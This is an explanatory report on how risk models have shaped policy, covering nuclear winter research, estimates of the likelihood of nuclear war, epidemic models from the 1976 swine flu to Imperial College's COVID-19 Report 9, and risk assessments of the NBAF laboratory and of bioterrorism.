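Height matters because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, has no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the particles and the air around them, which lifts them further.

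The soot then blocks sunlight from the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light. Crops fail because of cold, darkness and drought, and people can starve even in countries that were not bombed. Once the sky is dark enough, more soot adds little cooling.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the nuclear winter hypothesis in *Science* in December 1983. Their paper is usually known by their initials, TTAPS. Three of the five worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, so the federal government bore part of the cost. Their model predicted darkness at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. It was simple, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air and leaving out the heat stored in the oceans.

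The Defense Department asked the National Research Council to review the idea. In 1985 the council judged that a major war could severely affect much of the northern temperate zone, but that the uncertainties were too large for a firm prediction. Later models that included winds and oceans produced less extreme cooling. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the large official studies of the 1980s softened the worst forecasts but supported the general conclusion that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

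### Did nuclear winter help end the arms race?

Sagan argued that a first strike was irrational because, if the nuclear winter hypothesis was right, a country that destroyed its enemy without losing a city might still starve. Edward Teller argued that the climate effects were too uncertain to support such conclusions, and called Sagan a "propagandizer".

Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a popular Sunday magazine, in October 1983, almost two months before the paper came out. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, think this publicity worked, and credit the research with strengthening opposition to Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, helping to inspire a Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985, and keeping both sides in arms talks. Their best evidence is a remark by Mikhail Gorbachev, who told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on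 ending proliferation.

A leader's remark at a summit is weak evidence that the research caused the cuts. Gorbachev had other reasons to reduce the arsenal, including the state of the Soviet economy, and the research may mainly have given him a respectable argument for something he already wanted. The idea also has not stopped governments from planning to keep nuclear weapons for a long time. Ross notes that nearly all the nuclear-armed states are modernising or expanding their arsenals, and that America's next land-based missile is expected to stay in service until about 2075.

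### The dispute over soot

Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and other researchers modelled a war between India and Pakistan. In their scenario, each country explodes fifty 15-kiloton weapons, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and 5 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists seven studies of this case by 2019. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) assumed 150 million tonnes of soot. In both climate models it used, the world cooled by more than 8°C on average.

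The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scientists choose the amount of soot at the start of each simulation. The results show how the climate would respond to 5 or 150 million tonnes in the upper atmosphere, but not whether burning cities would put that much there.

In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled the same war but also simulated the earlier steps, including the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. In their simulation, much less soot reached the upper atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the Los Alamos work with an earlier study by university and civilian scientists, and traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire each group expected.

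Robock and his colleagues gave four reasons why the Los Alamos simulation might have kept the soot too low. They argued that it used too little fuel, which made the fire too weak, and too much wind, which can prevent a firestorm from forming. They also said that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which would push smoke higher, and that it stopped too early to follow the soot all the way up. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group described new simulations with a range of fuel loads and argued that its winds, at 2.4 metres a second, were light enough for a firestorm. The group accepted that the heat from condensation needed more work.

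Ross, writing for the Arms Control Association, notes that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He also complains that the laboratories, which have far more money, do not work with their civilian colleagues. The laboratories have an interest in the result, and many of their opponents want disarmament, but we can't work out how high smoke rises from either side's motives. Measurements would help more, but *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), the notice for a lecture by Toon, points out that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

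### What the official reviews have settled

In the defence act for 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole subject. The National Academies disclose that the National Nuclear Security Administration paid for the review. This part of the Energy Department oversees the weapons laboratories, so it was responsible for one side of the dispute. The committee had access to classified work on how much soot and dust a war would produce, but it had to leave out radioactive fallout.

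The committee did no modelling of its own, and its June 2025 report did not choose between the rival estimates or say how much cooling any particular war would cause. The committee thought that fires, emissions and how people would respond were especially uncertain. Nobody has good data on how much fuel a modern city contains, and existing fire models cannot handle streets full of rubble.

Many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than countries now have, and some assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal. The committee thought it more likely that a country would fire about half. It proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and asked government agencies to organise comparisons in which different research groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done. Such comparisons would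 be especially useful here because they could show whether the two camps disagree about the fuel, the fire or the smoke.

The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the report's launch, the Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible as long as the range still includes the extremes, which account for most of the potential deaths. The CISAC notice suggests that environmental and social collapse could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. It adds that, as of October 2026, no federal agency had set up the kind of research programme the committee recommended.

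The United Nations is making its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted for an independent panel to study the physical and social effects, from the first days to the following decades. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* records that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China voted in favour and the United States abstained. The Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists, who cover seven fields from radiation to economics, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office. The UN has since also created a scientific panel on AI.

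The nuclear panel is examining existing research and must report in 2027. It consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described its work as still under way in November. Before the research began, panel member Masao Tomonaga told reporters that he hoped to show "through the power of science" that nuclear war would annihilate the human race (Jiji Press, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). Critics could cite this remark as a sign that the conclusion came before the research.

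### How likely is a nuclear war?

The National Academies' 2023 study of nuclear risk reviewed methods for estimating the likelihood of nuclear war but gave no estimate. Its committee described seven ways a nuclear war might start:

- a preventive attack on a rival that is growing stronger;
- a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who seems about to strike;
- escalation from a smaller conflict;
- provocation by a third party;
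- an accident;
- a launch without authority;
- a launch based on false information.

The routes to nuclear war are not independent, which makes it hard to estimate a probability for each and add them up, as engineers do for a reactor. A false alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack, so a crisis can act like a shared cause that disables two reactor pumps at once.

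People also react to each other and to the analysis, whereas calculating a pump's failure rate does not change it. When Kennedy heard in 1963 that neither side could win, General Leon Johnson, who directed the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, said that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Rusk disagreed, arguing that if both sides believed nobody would use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far. The same estimate of damage could make war more or less likely, depending on how leaders responded to it.

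First-strike stability analysis, one method that tries to capture this interaction, compares what each side would gain by attacking first in a crisis. Suppose a country would lose 10 million people if it struck first and 70 million if it waited and the enemy struck. If it cares only about its own deaths, striking first looks better once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 10/70, or 14%. If striking first would still lose it 60 million people, perhaps because of nuclear winter, the chance would have to be above 86%. If the losses are equal, as in Kennedy's stalemate, striking first never looks better. The calculation shows how dangerous a crisis would be, but does not estimate how often such crises occur.

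Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the overall probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 was 61%. Spread evenly over those 66 years, that is about 1.4% a year. The fact that no such war occurred is weak evidence against the estimate, since there was still a 39% chance of no war if the estimate was right.

Given this uncertainty, the committee doubted that a single figure for the overall risk would help policymakers much. It thought risk analysis was more useful for comparing options, such as which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often. In the second phase of its study, the National Academies found that American agencies often used risk analysis for such narrow questions, and that few of their analyses covered the overall risk of nuclear war.

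## How did epidemic models shape pandemic plans and lockdowns?

Epidemic modellers have far more evidence than analysts of nuclear war, because infectious diseases break out every year and doctors record them. But people change their behaviour in response to an epidemic and to forecasts of it. A forecast can therefore help prevent the outcome it describes, which makes it hard to judge afterwards whether it was right.

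### Susceptible, infected, recovered

The simplest epidemic model sorts a population into people who can still catch the disease (susceptible), people who have it and can pass it on (infected), and people who have had it and are immune (recovered). Two rates govern how people move between these groups:

new infections per day = b × I × S/N

recoveries per day = I/D

N is the whole population, and S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people. D is the average number of days a person is infectious, and b is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. The basic reproduction number, R0, is b × D, the number of people that person would infect over the whole illness. If b is 0.4 and D is six days, R0 is 2.4.

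The actual reproduction number, R, falls as more people become immune or avoid each other. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1, so a small change near 1 can turn growth into decline, or the reverse. Ignoring immunity, 100 cases would lead to about 630,000 cases in the tenth round of infections if R were 2.4, 620 if it were 1.2 and 11 if it were 0.8.

With an R0 of 2.4 and no change in behaviour, R drops to 1 once 58% of people have had the disease. Infections continue after that because people who are already ill still infect others. The share z of the population that eventually catches the disease is the solution of z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), which is 88% here.

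This model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A more detailed kind simulates individuals in an imaginary population with the same ages, households, schools and workplaces as the real one. The disease passes between people who share a household, school or workplace, or who meet by chance. A modeller can then close the imaginary schools and count the infections. The results depend on many more assumptions than the simpler model's do, including how far people will obey the rules and whom they will meet instead.

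### Swine flu in 1976

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population against a strain of influenza, without an epidemic model and without anyone stating how likely an epidemic was. The fullest account is Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written after the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the two Harvard professors to draw lessons from the episode.

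Early that year a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. The government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus as swine flu, related to the virus blamed for about 500,000 American deaths in 1918. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, but by March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but none of them said so, because the figures were personal judgements. Kaplan and Garrick later argued against this kind of reticence. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum, meant for the White House, that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown".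 Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough to oblige the government to act. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

The advisers' private figures imply far fewer expected deaths than Mathews's million. If there was a 2% chance that the virus would spread, and a 2% chance that it would then be as deadly as in 1918, the chance of a million deaths was 1 in 2,500, which gives 400 expected deaths. If both chances were 20%, it was 1 in 25, which gives 40,000. Even 400 expected deaths might have justified spending $100 million on vaccine, Sencer's estimate of the cost. They would not so easily have justified injecting everyone before a second outbreak appeared, because a side effect that struck 1 person in 100,000 would harm about 2,000 people in a population of 200 million, whether or not the virus ever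 spread.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence should make the government stop and store the vaccine. Nobody answered him, and Sencer presented making and using the vaccine as a single choice in his memorandum. CDC staff had argued that air travel would spread the virus faster than doctors could vaccinate.

Congress provided $135 million. The programme vaccinated more than 40 million people from October, then stopped on 16 December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The pandemic never came, but that does not make the original decision wrong, since precautions against an unlikely disaster usually turn out to be unnecessary. Neustadt and Fineberg's more serious criticism is that officials committed themselves earlier than they had to and did not plan for changing their minds.

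### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

By contrast, models had a great deal of influence on British officials during the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a highly infectious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. The disease had spread to at least 57 farms before anyone confirmed it in February. The contingency plan assumed ten infected premises, according to Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020) in *Parallels, differences and lessons*, but the final number was 2,026.

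The agriculture ministry struggled to kill infected animals quickly enough, and an ad hoc group of modellers began to help set policy, as Kahn (2009) recounts in *Modeling disease spread*. On 26 March the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, convened a science group that included four modelling teams. The Imperial College London team included Roy Anderson and Neil Ferguson. The new policy was to slaughter animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on all neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The second part, called the contiguous cull, took effect in the last days of March.

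The models treated each farm much as other epidemic models treat a person. In the version used in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009), the chance that one farm infects another depends on how many cattle and sheep each has and on the distance between them. Killing the animals on farms neighbouring an infected one removes undetected infections and leaves fewer farms to which the virus can spread.

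Alex Donaldson, who ran the government's foot-and-mouth laboratory and sat in King's group, opposed the contiguous cull. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016), he complains that Imperial's model ignored the large differences between species and assumed that a whole herd caught the virus at once and gave off the maximum amount of it until slaughter. He says that he and his colleague, the group's two foot-and-mouth specialists from the laboratory, were for long periods "spectators" while the modellers talked. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) adds that slaughter on infected farms and a ban on moving livestock had controlled the spread a week before the contiguous cull started.

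This timing shows that the contiguous cull did not turn the epidemic round, but the cull may still have helped. The last case came on 30 September, and without the cull the decline might have lasted longer or included more cases. Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without the cull, and found that fewer farms would lose their animals if officials culled every neighbouring farm. Their model distinguished between species, which answers one of Donaldson's objections. But it was not an independent test, because it was developed from a model used in 2001 and fitted to data from the same epidemic.

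The forecasts made in 2001 closely matched the later case numbers, but they assumed a cull, so their accuracy does not show what would have happened without one. The models were also much better at predicting regional patterns than at predicting which farms would be infected. According to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*, one model reproduced the regional pattern well but identified only about 12% of the farms that caught the disease.

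Not all of the slaughter resulted from modelling, though critics sometimes blame the models for all of it. Officials culled animals on 8,570 farms as a precaution, but 3,260 of these farms belonged to other programmes, such as a cull of sheep within three kilometres of an infected farm, which Donaldson says did not come from modelling. The remaining 5,312 include farms that vets had identified by traditional methods. More than two million other animals were slaughtered for welfare reasons, because farmers could not move or feed them.

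The government commissioned three inquiries. Iain Anderson's, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), accepted that the preventive culls had helped control the disease, but described how decisions became "haphazard and messy" and put the total cost at over £8 billion. It recommended that the government fully consider the wider economic effects of disease control, because closing footpaths had badly hurt tourism. According to Donaldson, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, thought it unsatisfactory to rely on models developed during an outbreak.

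### Plans for closing schools

By then the US government had begun to pay for models in advance. In 2004 the National Institutes of Health set up the Models of Infectious Disease Agent Study (MIDAS), a network of research groups. An outbreak of bird flu in Asia had made an influenza pandemic seem more likely, and a vaccine matched to the new strain would not be ready for the first months of one. Between 2005 and 2007, Ferguson's group and others simulated what governments could do until a vaccine was ready.

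Three of these groups used their own models to simulate the same imaginary outbreak in a population of 8.6 million, similar to Chicago's. The National Academies later recommended this kind of comparison for nuclear winter. All three groups found that combining several partial measures early, such as closing schools, keeping the sick at home and reducing contact at work, could greatly reduce the number of people who fell ill. But they had little data on how well these measures work, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. Planners also had evidence from 1918, when American cities that acted early had fewer deaths overall, although infections rose again when they lifted the restrictions.

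In February 2007 the CDC issued guidance based on this idea of combining measures. For the most severe pandemics, it advised closing schools for up to 12 weeks, isolating the sick at home, asking their households to quarantine voluntarily, and reducing contact between adults. The guidance was written for influenza, which children spread readily.

### Report 9

Ferguson's group adapted its influenza model when COVID-19 appeared. On 16 March 2020 it published the results as its ninth report on the disease, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The Medical Research Council, a public body, helped fund the work. The report had not been peer-reviewed, as the government acknowledged on its page for it.

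The model placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces across Great Britain and the United States. About a third of infections took place at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. The group assumed an R0 of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. In the model, 81% of people would catch the virus if nobody did anything, slightly fewer than the 88% from the simple model, probably in part because people in households and schools keep meeting others who have already caught it.

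The group estimated that the virus killed 0.9% of those infected. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so anyone could check the main result on paper:

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 = about 474,000 deaths

Ferguson and colleagues estimated 510,000 British deaths. Rounding and variation in the death rate by age could explain the small difference. The same calculation for 330 million Americans gives 2.4 million deaths. The report's figure was lower, at 2.2 million, because the American population is younger. The simulation was therefore hardly needed for the most famous numbers, which depended mainly on the fatality rate. The group's own range for that rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which alone would put British deaths anywhere from about 210,000 to 740,000.

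The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. Ferguson and colleagues distinguished mitigation, which slows an epidemic but leaves R above 1, from suppression, which pushes R below 1. The best mitigation policy they found was to isolate people with symptoms, quarantine their households and keep the over-70s away from others for a few months. In the simulation, this halved deaths to about 250,000, but hospitals still needed at least eight times as many critical care beds as they had.

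Closing schools as well slightly lowered the peak number of people in hospital, but it cut the share of deaths that mitigation prevented from 49% to 29%. With schools shut for three months, fewer people became immune, so more people caught the virus when all the measures ended together.

To model suppression, the group simulated distancing by the whole population. Distancing would start whenever critical care units diagnosed more than a set number of new cases in a week, and stop when cases had fallen by three-quarters. The table gives results for a threshold of 100 cases. Great Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds.

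| Policy in Great Britain | Deaths in two years | Peak critical care beds needed | Share of time under distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 | None |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing | 87,000 | 11,000 | 83% |
| Isolation, distancing and closed schools and universities | 19,000 | 2,000 | 88% |
| All four measures | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time" and would have to continue, with interruptions, until there was a vaccine, perhaps for 18 months or more. Even their strictest package of measures did not include a complete lockdown that kept people from going to work.

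### How much did Report 9 change?

On the day the report came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel. He ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The government had received much of the analysis before the public did, so the timing doesn't show that the report caused both decisions. The Imperial group had given earlier results to SAGE, the government's emergency scientific advisers, at the beginning of March. On 13 March, Britain had formally moved from trying to contain the virus to trying to delay it, and other countries were already imposing the kinds of restrictions the report examined.

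All four governments in the United Kingdom already knew that up to 80% of people might catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. Imperial College London's Report 9 then projected almost the same figure, 81%.

Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had ruled out mitigation only "in the last few days", because experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need critical care, and the health service had become more certain how many it could treat. Yet even with half as many of these patients, mitigation would have needed about four times the available beds. The earlier estimates were therefore high enough to rule it out, if someone had asked for them to be compared with the number of beds.

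Report 9 probably brought the decision forward by some days and made it easier to defend. It also had an effect in the United States, where Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, cited it at a news conference the same day and highlighted its finding on household quarantine. Even without the report, both governments could see that Italian hospitals were filling up.

### Code, behaviour and cost

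Critics first attacked the software. Ferguson said he had written thousands of lines of undocumented code more than 13 years earlier, and the group released only a tidied-up version. Programmers found that two runs from the same starting point could give different results. The group replied that such models are random by design, so modellers average many runs. It later published the files behind its main British tables, *CovidSim Report 9*, with a certificate from an independent service that checks whether others can reproduce a computation.

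That rules out a programming mistake as the source of the numbers, but a correctly written program still gives wrong results if its assumptions are wrong. Comparing the results with those of a different model is a better check. Another British group estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would cause 350,000 deaths, with a range of 170,000 to 480,000. This is lower than 510,000, but it leads to the same conclusion about what hospitals faced.

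Critics also objected to the assumptions about behaviour. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued that the headline death tolls "were never plausible" because people would protect themselves without orders. Ferguson and colleagues had themselves called the absence of any such change "unlikely", and used the scenario as a baseline for comparing policies. But politicians and newspapers repeated the figure of 510,000 deaths without mentioning that it assumed no change in behaviour. Subtracting the actual death toll from that figure to calculate the lives saved by lockdown wrongly counts those saved by precautions people would have taken anyway.

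The group also had to guess how people would respond to the measures. It assumed that 70% of households would comply with isolation and 50% with quarantine, and that general distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by three-quarters. Almost 227,000 people died of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom between March 2020 and May 2023, according to the BBC's *What else did Baroness Hallett say?* (2024). That is far more than in any of the suppression scenarios. The comparison is rough, because the real measures began later and changed often, and new variants emerged, but it does not suggest that the group was simply too pessimistic.

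Ferguson's opponents also listed his earlier forecasts. *So the real scandal is*, a post on a statistics blog, reproduces one such list, which includes a forecast of up to 50,000 deaths from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. The actual number was 177. An "up to" figure is the top of a range, so a lower outcome doesn't refute it. But a range wide enough to fit almost any result gives a minister little help, and quoting only the top is misleading.

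The most serious weakness is that the modelling left out the harm suppression would do. Ferguson and colleagues said openly that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications. That was a reasonable limit for epidemiologists to set, but they went on to call suppression the only viable strategy, and whether a strategy is viable depends partly on the harm it does. Their model could show that hospitals would be overwhelmed, but it did not include the months of lost schooling, work and company that had to be weighed against this. As Kent had said of the collider physicists, experts on a hazard have no special authority to decide what risk is acceptable. Eighteen years earlier, the foot-and-mouth inquiry had asked the government to do this wider analysis itself.

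### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, with a national plan from 2011 that dealt with influenza. Officials had not rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and they "virtually abandoned" the plan when Covid-19 arrived, according to *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024).

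One reason was that planners relied on a single reasonable worst case for each hazard. For influenza, they could count on antiviral drugs and, after some months, a vaccine, so contact tracing seemed less important. For a new infectious disease, they expected something like the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus. That outbreak caused 251 cases in Toronto, so the National Risk Register allowed for only 100 deaths from a new disease. Neither scenario covered a new virus that spread as easily as influenza and had no treatment.

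The phrase can also mislead, because ministers take a worst case to be something that probably won't happen. In early 2020 the figure of 80% was close to what modellers expected if nobody acted, and the government was doing very little. An estimate that depends on a decision is not a worst case in the ordinary sense, so officials need to say which decision it assumes.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. Auditors had recommended much the same after the foot-and-mouth epidemic. More scenarios will not help unless someone also estimates how likely each one is. The models described here do not estimate this, because they start with a virus already spreading, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and calculate what happens next.

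The second report, in November 2025, covered political decisions. The Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" and summed up the response as "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It concluded that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because governments had failed to act earlier. Faster action and a working system for testing and tracing might have made the compulsory lockdown in March unnecessary.

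Ministers also took only part of the modellers' advice. Report 9 predicted that infections would rebound whenever restrictions ended, and that a more successful first suppression would lead to a larger next wave. Yet the Inquiry found that none of the four governments paid enough attention to the possibility of a second wave, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. England went back into lockdown in November 2020.

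The Inquiry's most widely reported number is a modelled estimate from Ferguson's team. The Inquiry found that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave (Ireland, 2025, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*). Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdowns, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

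They are right about the status of the number, and it would have been better to ask a group that had not advised on the original decision. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. If infections double every five days, a week's delay makes an epidemic 2.6 times larger. The more people had already changed their behaviour after the Prime Minister's appeal of 16 March, the less a compulsory lockdown would have added that week.

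Better data would have helped more than a better model. Ferguson told the UK Parliament that modellers did not know how many people were infected until a national survey began testing households. The government could have reduced this uncertainty by starting the survey sooner.

### A standing forecasting centre

In August 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, funded by that year's pandemic relief act. AONL's *CDC to open disease forecasting center* (2021) reported that it would bring together modellers, emergency staff and communication specialists. The center was meant to save officials from having to assemble modellers after an outbreak had begun, as Britain did in 2001.

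The centre now uses the reproduction number to estimate whether COVID-19 and influenza infections are growing or shrinking in each state. It has modelled how immunity affects the spread of mpox, and it runs Insight Net, a network that develops tools for public health agencies. Before each winter it combines expert judgement, past data and simulated scenarios into an outlook for respiratory disease.

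The CDC also publishes evaluations comparing its past outlooks with what happened. Few of the modellers in this history could check their work this way. Regular scoring should reveal recurring errors such as consistent overestimation. It will be less useful for judging forecasts of a new virus, because the death rate, the routes of infection and the public's response are all unknown at the start.

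## Can models cope with laboratory accidents and deliberate attackers?

Governments have paid for models of how epidemics spread, and also for estimates of how likely an outbreak is to begin through a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. The chance of an accident depends heavily on how often trained people make mistakes, and there is little data on that. The chance of an attack, like the chance of AI misuse, depends on someone who can study the defences and look for a way round them.

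### A laboratory in Kansas

In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of a new animal-disease laboratory, the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF). It would replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island, and study foot-and-mouth disease, which had cost Britain more than £8 billion in 2001. Federal auditors doubted DHS's analysis of how the virus might spread from the new site. Congress therefore ordered DHS to assess the risk and asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its assessment. Congress withheld construction money until the review was complete.

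DHS's figures implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers thought both figures could be significantly higher, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010). Lawrence Journal-World (2010) quoted their chairman, Ronald Atlas, as saying that the assessment had many legitimate conclusions but "was not entirely accurate or valid". The reviewers also called it "a solid starting point".

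Congress told DHS to revise the assessment and withheld the money a second time. The 2012 revision estimated the risk to be about a thousand times lower.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Accidents included | The two riskiest kinds | 142 events |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects, and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
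| Expected loss over 50 years, if an outbreak costs $9 to $50 billion | $6 to $35 billion | $10 to $55 million |

The laboratory was expected to cost $1.14 billion. On the first estimate, the expected loss from an outbreak was at least five times that cost, and on the second it was at most a twentieth of it. KCUR (2012), a Kansas City radio station, used the headline "Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release", although DHS had only lowered its estimate of that risk.

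### Better plans or kinder assumptions?

Some of the fall may have been real. By 2012 the architects had finished 65% of the design, so the analysts had much fuller plans to work from, and the new review committee thought those plans sound. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found that DHS had not clearly taken the design changes into account. For example, the architects had strengthened the building against tornadoes, but the tornado estimate did not reflect this.

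The assumptions about people had changed much more. In 2010 DHS had concluded that human error was the most likely cause of an escape, and the first review committee agreed. In 2012 DHS estimated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than the laboratory's own operations. That implies a chance of only about one in a million per year that a mistake or an equipment fault would release the virus. To get such low figures, the analysts assumed in at least one scenario that NBAF's staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers at similar laboratories, and they gave little justification for this.

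Optimistic errors compound when an analyst multiplies probabilities. Suppose the virus can escape only if three precautions fail, and each fails independently 1 time in 10. The chance of an escape is then 1 in 1,000, but an analyst who assumes that each fails 1 time in 100 will get 1 in a million. Each input is wrong by a factor of 10 and the answer is wrong by a factor of 1,000, which is about the size of the drop between DHS's two estimates. The committee found that DHS called its values conservative when they were often the reverse, and that it sometimes picked the lowest figure available when other data suggested a higher risk.

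DHS had also treated all the events as independent. The same mistake makes two reactor pumps with a shared weakness look far safer than they are. It accounted for random variation but not for gaps in knowledge, so the results looked more precise than the evidence justified. Its estimate of the damage relied on detection systems, emergency plans and vaccine supplies that officials hoped to have by 2020. For the most dangerous pathogens, DHS considered only the special risks of handling large infected animals and ignored the other risks in that part of the building.

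The committee thought other errors had led the analysts to overstate the risks from earthquakes and tornadoes. The analysts had used a measure of ground shaking unsuited to a low building, which may have exaggerated the frequency of dangerous earthquakes by a factor of 20. They had also assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus. Because some errors raised the estimate of total risk and others lowered it, adding a safety margin could not correct it, and the committee did not offer a figure of its own.

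The committee praised the second assessment as a substantial improvement in method, but concluded that it was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk. It also said that the country needed a laboratory of this kind, and that flaws in the risk assessment did not mean the building itself was poor. Congress had made the money conditional on a completed review, not a favourable one, and the government then built the laboratory in Manhattan. The reviews delayed the project and forced DHS to redo its analysis, but the reviewers never accepted any of its risk estimates.

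### Terrorists as random events

Both NBAF assessments left out deliberate attacks. DHS had assessed those separately, after a presidential directive of April 2004 required it to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, built the first assessment, which DHS completed in 2006 and classified as secret. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that the assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk, using probabilities from dozens of weapons experts and several simulations of the consequences.

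DHS took its method from nuclear safety, and the National Academies note that DHS cited NUREG-1150, the study of five reactors, as a basic reference. An event tree traced each hypothetical attack from the decision to attack to the casualties. Where a reactor analyst would estimate the chance that a valve sticks, the experts estimated the chance that a terrorist would choose a particular agent or target.

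DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method, and the review committee rejected this step in its 2008 report. Terrorists, unlike failing valves, may choose their targets based on what the police are guarding. For choices this complex, the committee wrote, the probability of an attacker's action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An invented example shows what can go wrong. An attack on target A would kill 1,000 people and an attack on target B would kill 800. Experts estimate an 80% chance that a terrorist would choose A. The government can guard A heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100, or guard both targets lightly, which halves the deaths at each.

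| Defence | Deaths if A is the target | Deaths if B is the target | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Guard A heavily | 100 | 800 | 240 | 800 |
| Guard both lightly | 500 | 400 | 480 | 500 |

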